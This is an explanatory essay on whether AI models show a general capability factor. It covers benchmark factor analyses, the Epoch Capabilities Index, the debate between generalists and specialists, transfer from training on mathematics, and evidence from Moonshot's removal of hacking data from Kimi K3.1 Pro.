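Researchers have applied these methods to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an early attempt from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit where social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

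Ilić and Gignac had many more models to work with. They began with 3,862 from the public repository Hugging Face, where many entries are slight variants of one another. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, then removed more by comparing names and sizes, which left 591 models. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Larger samples, with fewer near-duplicates removed, gave very similar results. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for the four kinds of test but found only one besides the general factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or merely achievement, meaning how much the models had already learned.

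The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the research organisation Epoch AI tracks newer ones. It used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, and found a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the categories reflected largely separate abilities, the gap between these medians should be much larger.

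This agreement is the justification for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{expected result}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply results improve with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from the published results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

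A ten-point gain is supposed to mean the same anywhere on this scale, but only because of the assumed shape of the curve. General ability still has no natural unit, and Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity capture some of this specialised ability. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

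Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, looked for what a single score leaves out. The first principal component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to all of the main benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions to coding. Of the remaining components, only the second was larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and only slightly. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weight to understanding video and to very hard mathematics. This combination puzzled the analyst until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

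The table of results behind this analysis had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates from the most similar models. This could make the data look more orderly than complete testing would. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) later reported a similar result using different benchmarks and a different method. Across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support keeping a second factor.

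Haznitrama and colleagues took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They therefore adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular mental functions. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one condition when a text description accompanied the picture. The description added no new information, so the difficulty lay in using the information already in the picture.

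Another of the tests, a set of picture puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The comparison covered at most ten models, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it shows how a general factor depends on the choice of tests. A model's score on a factor extracted from ten similar benchmarks may be a poor guide to its performance on a different kind of task. Human tests have the same limitation in principle, but psychologists have had a century to try different tests.

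### Size and release date

AI models also differ from human test-takers in ways that could create a general factor without any general ability. One difference is size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

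That is a substantial drop, but 0.48 is about the average correlation between mental tests in people. Size predicted a little under half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor, so most of it had some other source. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor breaks up into several smaller ones in a model that takes size into account, but this model also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The dominant factor broke up in almost the same way in a version with the S-curve but without size, so the change of curve seems to be the main cause.

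Kearns rightly argues that size is a design choice and shouldn't count as a capability, but size could still cause one. If larger networks learn every kind of pattern better, then size produces a general ability, and removing the effect of size removes part of the ability being measured. If larger models instead tend to come from companies that also spend more on every separate skill, then size is only a marker of spending, but the correlations look the same.

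Release date raises a similar problem. Suppose that developers improve mathematics and translation by completely separate work, and that their models score as follows.

| Release year | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, although no improvement in either one has helped the other. Any two things that grow over the same years will be correlated. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. One series in its data runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

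Krakauer found that release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on five major benchmarks. Among the 19 models with results on all five, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted the score predicted by release date from each actual score, to measure how good each model was for its time. The first component still explained 77% of the variance in these adjusted scores, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71.

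Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't create all of it. Models that are better than their contemporaries at one skill tend to be better at the others. This doesn't prove that they have a general ability, because a rich company can outspend its rivals on every skill at once. The adjusted figure may also be too low. If a general ability has been growing year by year, subtracting the trend removes some of it, along with the correlation that arises only because separate skills improved over the same period.

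### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. To avoid the effect of time, he divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The last column below is calculated from his average correlations, using the formula for equally correlated tests.

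| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92.5% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise after they had all relied on larger networks and more data. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a great deal.

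But the 64% comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer to run his usual comparison with randomly shuffled data, and he describes the second component as suggestive. The earlier decline is based on only slightly more data, with seven models in each period. On five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods.

The general factor could also decline because models are nearing the maximum scores on benchmarks, rather than because they are specialising. As models approach the maximum, the differences between their scores shrink until they are mostly noise. This noise is uncorrelated across benchmarks, so the general factor weakens even if the models' underlying abilities are as closely related as ever. Krakauer notes that benchmarks lose their usefulness for factor analysis in this way, and several in his study were close to their limits by the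 end.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs needs similar caution. After he subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark then has to be below it on another. If the five remainders are equally variable, their average correlation has to be $-1/4$ whatever the models are like, which is almost exactly the −0.24 he found.

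The arithmetic fixes only the average correlation, so the pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This looks like the middle layer of Carroll's hierarchy, where broad groups of skills sit beneath a general factor. But the link between competition mathematics and graduate-level science was far weaker among models from mid-2024 than among those from the year before, so these groups may be less stable than the ones found in people.

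### Four axes instead of one

All of these studies compare models with other models. Adding people to the same scale causes a more serious problem. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single capability score cannot represent this difference, because the test-taker with the higher score would be expected to do better on every benchmark.

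An extension of the Epoch index from the summer of 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Its test-takers include nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts. The expected result becomes

$$c+(1-c)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_k\theta_k-d\right),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, $a_k$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, $d$ is the difficulty, $c$ is the score from pure guessing, and $\sigma$ is the same S-curve as before. Because the abilities are added together, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

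The developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers GPQA, other tests of biology and chemistry, and advanced mathematics.
- Agentic capabilities cover long tasks, such as software projects and freelance jobs, in which a model has to act and not just answer.
- "Legacy QA" consists mainly of older question-and-answer tests that models had largely mastered by 2024.

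The resulting profiles are uneven. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human level on the scientific axis and about equal to a skilled generalist on the agentic one. They had probably passed the average person, but not the experts, on abstract puzzles. The scientific result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests reward breadth of recall. Even specialists with doctorates got only 43% on the chemistry questions, compared with 81% for the best model. The human lead on the older tests is even weaker evidence, because nobody had run those tests on the latest models.

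The four-axis model predicts results left out of the fitting much better than a single axis does. This is good evidence that one number is too few, but weaker evidence for these particular four axes. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six results. With so little data, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different sets of axes. To get the runs to agree, the developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The first assumption takes part of Spearman's finding about people for granted instead of testing it. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently on the agentic axis.

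Performance can also vary widely within one of these areas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between August and mid-October, coding agents working on the company's own AI research succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on work that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases do not measure ability alone.

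A general factor in ability would mean that models that are better at one task also tend to be better at another. The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't show whether this is so, because one of the tasks may simply be harder, just as most people find long division harder than addition although the two skills go together. To test for a general factor in research skill, OpenAI would have to compare many models on both tasks. The gap matters more for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which treats designing machines as one activity. AI research consists of many activities, and those that machines do badly could hold back the rest.

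### One deep ability, or many that cost money

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor in AI models. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. Raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all these abilities at once. Benchmark results look roughly the same in both worlds.

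The history of AI has examples that fit each explanation. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent explanation. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Nobody had worked on each of those improvements separately, which favours the deep explanation.

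Epoch AI takes the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on its models' ability to code and act independently, and they became very good at both without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If there were only one ability to improve, a company's priorities could not have produced this difference. The component is barely distinguishable from noise, though, and much smaller than the first component. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. That spending would make little sense if models improved at everything without it, but the material could still be improving the models generally as a by-product.

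A model like Thomson's lies between these extremes. Following instructions, keeping track of a long document and noticing one's own mistakes are separate skills, but each is useful in many tasks. A developer who improved one of them while working on programming would also make the AI better at legal research and customer service, but not at recognising shapes in pictures. This would produce a strong general factor, with smaller groups of skills underneath and a few tasks that barely correlate with the rest. The AI studies have found roughly that pattern, but this doesn't prove the model right, because a hierarchy with a single general ability at the top would look much the same.

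The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, a company that set out to build a better programmer would also get a better strategist and a better persuader, whether it wanted them or not. In the contingent world, broad progress would continue only while developers kept spending, because they would have to pay for gains on each benchmark separately. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle would stop developers from covering every task this way. Models could therefore become capable at nearly all tasks in either world, and someone looking only at the finished model might not be able to tell which world had produced it.

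Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which biases the selection. More correlations are unlikely to settle the question. An experiment that trains a model on one skill and measures the effect on others could test it directly.

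## How does optimising for one task differ from building general ability?

Researchers have run many experiments of that kind since 2025, usually by training a language model on mathematics and then testing it on other tasks. The results are easier to interpret if we distinguish between narrowness in an AI system's objective (what its training rewards), its training data, and its competence (what it can do afterwards). People often assume these go together, so that a system with one simple objective will end up with one skill.

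### Objective, data and competence

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is narrow in all three respects. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with nothing but the rules. Like the Leela network, its neural network gives each legal move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and forecasts the result, here as a number $v$ from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends with the result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

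$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first part shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the rest shrinks as the network's immediate preferences approach the ones that the search found. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better targets. After about nine hours and 44 million games, on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played better than the Stockfish of its day.

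DeepMind trained AlphaZero's chess network on 44 million games of chess, and the finished network could do nothing else. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go and the Japanese game shogi but trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the method was more general than any of the networks it produced.

The objective of a basic language model is just as simple. For each word $w_t$ in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training reduces the average of

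$$-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A model that gave the actual next word a probability of one half loses one bit, and a model that gave it one quarter loses two. This formula contains nothing specific to arithmetic, law or chess, but the texts cover all of them. If a bank statement shows an opening balance of 240 and a withdrawal of 65, a model can predict the next figure reliably only if it can subtract. Web text contains millions of such tests on almost every subject, so one narrow objective rewards a very wide range of skills.

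To develop general ability, a model needs broad data and must also be large and flexible enough to learn the patterns in it. A program that only counted which word most often follows each word could be trained on the same text with the same objective, but it would never learn to subtract.

| System | Objective | Training data | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Win the game | Its own chess games | Chess |
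| Basic language model | Predict the next word | Text on almost every subject | Broad |
| Language model with extra training on mathematics | Get the right answer | Mathematics problems | Better at mathematics, with gains and losses elsewhere |

The distinction matters for the classic argument about AI risk. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has an extremely narrow final goal, but it is dangerous only because it is broadly competent. Language models are evidence that training on a simple objective can produce broad competence, but not that the resulting system has that objective as its own goal.

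### Are people general?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether any real intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they don't have the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what a cat can.

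Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

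*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., February 2026) argues that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We feel general, on this account, because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, in the paper's view, is good at chess only by human standards.

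Each side has picked a standard that makes its own conclusion easy to reach. With unlimited memory, an ordinary laptop is also a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason, because being able to run any program is very different from being able to find the right one. The sliver argument's standard is too strict. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has to cover about $10^{30}$ combinations. Almost all such rules are random lists of answers, far too long for any brain or computer to store. People cannot learn them, but nobody has a use for them either, so their existence is little evidence of how widely human ability extends over tasks that matter to someone.

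Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Instead of artificial general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which they acknowledge is close to Chollet's definition. Most people would call such a system extremely general. The substantive disagreement is over how to build one, and whether a single system that covers many tasks has to be worse at each of them.

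### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues think that specialised systems usually outperform general ones at their chosen tasks. They argue that, given limited energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over many, and that the share for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner can gain on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. They draw a parallel with biology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which owed its accuracy to training and design choices aimed at that one problem. They expect that an AI that also folds laundry will probably not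 match the best program for predicting protein shapes.

The argument about energy assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others. Suppose instead that a system's score on a task is $\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{s}$, where $c$ is the effort spent on skills that every task uses and $s$ is the effort spent on skills that only this task uses. The square roots represent diminishing returns. With 100 units of effort, a specialist does best by spending 50 on each kind of skill, and scores about 14.1. A generalist that must do equally well on ten tasks does best by spending about 91 on the shared skills and 0.9 on the skills specific to each task, and scores about 10.5 on all ten.

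A specialist outperforms a generalist at its own task when both have the same budget, as Goldfeder and colleagues say. But a generalist with a budget of 182 scores 14.1 on every task, while ten specialists with that score would need a combined budget of 1,000. If the tasks had no skills in common, the generalist would also need 1,000. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much the skills for different tasks overlap, and on whether a company will pay more for one system that does everything than for any single specialist.

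Olympiad mathematics is a useful test because researchers have seriously tried both approaches on it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Both read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time human contestants get.

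General-purpose models thus overtook specialised provers within a year, in a field that looks ideal for specialists. But the generalists had larger budgets, and Google had given its model extra training on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The larger budgets explain the result better than the idea that breadth does not weaken performance on individual tasks. In chess, the specialised Leela network still outplays general language models by hundreds of rating points, perhaps because seeing good moves at a glance has little in common with anything else those models learn.

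Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception that makes their claim hard to refute. They write that a general system could match the specialist if it specialises internally, for example by sending each question to a dedicated part of the network. Many large models do work this way. But anyone could then explain a general model's success by saying that it contains specialists, and the claim would no longer predict which kind of system will perform better. It would still be a reasonable hypothesis about how broad competence works within a model.

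### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Researchers can measure how much skills overlap by measuring transfer, the change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can be positive or negative. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields.

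To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, in this case correct ones written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. It wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

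| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both copies became far better at mathematics. The imitator became worse at all three of the other tasks in the table, while the RL copy improved at them. Huan and colleagues also compared each copy's choice of words with the original model's. RL had changed the model much less, and many of the words it affected were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Imitation had affected all sorts of words, including many irrelevant to the problem. This makes sense because RL selects among solutions the model already writes, while imitation pushes it towards another model's style.

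Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index. For each group of tests, they work out the average relative gain, $\Delta R$, so that a rise from 20% to 30% counts as a gain of one half. The index for a group is then

$$TI=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}.$$

An index of 20 means the relative gain on those tests was a fifth of the gain in mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse. The RL copy had an index of 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. For the imitator, the figures were 68.6 and −41.2.

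The sign of the index is more trustworthy than its size. Most of the RL copy's gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the RL copy 65.4%. Without that test, the index would be about 15. A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index. The highest value in the experiment, 741.5, came from a second imitator, whose average mathematics score had risen by less than five points.

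A later study suggests that even the low starting score was partly due to how the model was tested. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same original model on the same planning benchmark with a different procedure, and it scored 54.3%. Some apparent transfer in these experiments is probably a model learning to finish its answers and put them in the expected form, which is a real improvement but isn't the same as learning to plan.

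Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. A few of those changes were tiny, but others were large. If mathematics simply taught a model to reason, both models should have improved at other kinds of reasoning.

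| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

The two models differed in prior training as well as maker. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer a question at all. Gemma also learned less mathematics from the same problems. On a standard set of 500 questions, its score rose from 80.9% to 82.9%, while Qwen's rose from 75.5% to 87.4%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, but it does refute any simple rule that training on mathematics improves, or harms, a particular skill.

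The results from Cheng, Huang and colleagues also weaken the earlier finding that RL protects a model's other abilities. Qwen's score on the instruction-following test fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a slight gain. Imitation was still riskier, cutting Gemma's programming score from 30.5% to 8.9%. Both models trained by imitation scored zero on a test of spotting false statements, where guessing yes or no should get about half the answers right. A score so far below chance suggests that the models had stopped answering in the required form, so their knowledge may have survived.

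### How the same training can help or harm

To explain the opposite shifts, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after RL. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. Two answers counted as the same strategy if they represented the problem the same way and relied on the same key idea, even if their notation differed. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies across its 16 answers, while the trained model used one of those three, a binary search, every time.

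Their mathematical model divides an answer into two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. RL on a set of problems makes a strategy more likely whenever it leads to correct answers, and some of that change spreads to any new problem that resembles the training problems. To find which strategies benefit on a new problem, take each strategy in turn, pick out the training problems it solves, and add up how similar they are to the new one. The theorem states that if training continues to its limit, with only a vanishingly small penalty for departing from the original model, the strategies with the highest total survive and all others disappear. The survivors keep the same proportions to one another as before. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new problem becomes

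$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $S$ is the set of surviving strategies, $M$ is the set of strategies that would work, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gave them.

For example, suppose that a model facing a new problem tries algebra 40% of the time, a systematic search 30%, checking cases 20% and drawing a diagram 10%. Training on mathematics favours algebra and checking cases equally and eliminates the other two approaches, so the probability of algebra rises to 67% and that of checking cases to 33%. The model's chance of choosing the right approach has then risen from 20% to 33% if the new problem needs case-checking, but fallen from 30% to zero if it needs a search. A second model that started with different probabilities could have different gains and losses from the same training, as Qwen and Gemma did.

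The theorem also gives a reason why imitation does more damage. RL strengthens every strategy that gets the right answer, but imitation strengthens only the ones the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, case-checking would disappear too.

Reweighting can make a model solve problems that it almost never solved before. A model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability $p$ has a $1-(1-p)^N$ chance of succeeding at least once in $N$ attempts. If $p$ is one in ten thousand, that chance is 10% for 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the rare successful strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%, although the model has learned no new strategy. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training on mathematics alone. When the training also included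 5,000 programming problems, the share reached 67%.

The opposite can also happen. On the 2024 AIME competition, RL doubled the share of problems that the model solved on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The fall amounts to only two problems out of 30, but the theorem predicts such a fall if training eliminates an unusual strategy needed to solve a few problems.

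This account assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it leaves out the possibility of new ones. The data don't rule them out. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time, so many of these strategies were probably old ones that the sample had missed. The theorem also assumes that the model's representation of problems never changes, which is unlikely to be strictly true of a real network. And using the theorem to forecast side effects requires knowing which strategies a new task needs.

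In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found signs that some skills need direct training. They used RL to train copies of two older Qwen models on 3,000 problems each from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, table reading and simulation (working out what a program would do without running it). Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training came from another field, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same field.

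Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the models' pretraining data. Mathematics, programming and science are common in that data, so RL in almost any field can bring out skills the models already have in these subjects. Logic grids and large tables are rarer, so a model has to acquire the skills for them. This fits reweighting in the familiar fields and suggests that RL does more than reweight in the others. The researchers also found that training only on harder problems improved results within a field but reduced transfer to other fields, which gives some support to the claim that pushing one skill to its limit reduces breadth.

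Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found even less transfer. They trained Qwen models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on new mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. Their gains in programming and science were marginal, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. So training can improve one skill while barely helping or even harming closely related ones, including in larger models.

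These results fall between the "deep" and "contingent" worlds that Epoch AI described. Training on 48,000 mathematics problems made a model worse at using software tools, which should not happen if one underlying ability governed everything, but better at a planning puzzle, which should not happen if every skill were separate. Thomson's picture of many elements, each useful in several tasks, fits better if we add that strengthening one element can suppress another. But all of these experiments used fairly small models and trained them briefly in one or two fields. The largest companies train on hundreds of fields at once, which could favour habits that are useful everywhere over tricks that suit only one field.

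### Taking hacking out of the training

An October 2026 release by the Chinese company Moonshot gives some evidence of transfer at that scale. Its model Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion parameters, and adds much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of the new model trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

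In the test Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets included recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training. It traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security exercises among the RL tasks, then removed both while keeping ordinary programming.

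The new training raised the score by 57.2 points when it included hacking material and by 47.7 points when it did not, so about five-sixths of the improvement appears to have come from learning other things. This is plausible because someone attacking a program has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it will fail, test the guess and keep going after many failures. Ordinary programming uses all of these skills too.

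However, percentage points understate the effect of removing the hacking material, because a score of 90.5% leaves little room for improvement. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to convert results into capability, the hacking material accounts for about 27% of the improvement instead of 17%, so most of the gain still came without it.

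It is less certain whether that gain spilled over into an untrained domain. Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training, but K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. The extra RL may have taught the model to use that knowledge, much as RL on mathematics seems to bring out strategies that a model already has. The filter may also have missed a good deal, because ordinary programming data contains some lessons in hacking. A programmer who fixes a security flaw usually explains what was wrong, and that explanation is nearly a description of how to exploit it. The hint and the source code also make the test easier for a good programmer with little experience of attacks.

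The released model also shows this ability outside Moonshot's own test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built by the institute. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Kimi K3 is evidence that hacking ability doesn't automatically keep pace with general ability. British and American government institutes tested it in July 2026 on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. K3 had done well on general benchmarks, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on this one, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) raises distillation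 as a possible explanation: Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on the outputs of other companies' models. A model trained on another's everyday answers would learn the skills those answers often use and miss the ones they rarely use. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, good results on popular benchmarks can overstate how broad a model's ability is.

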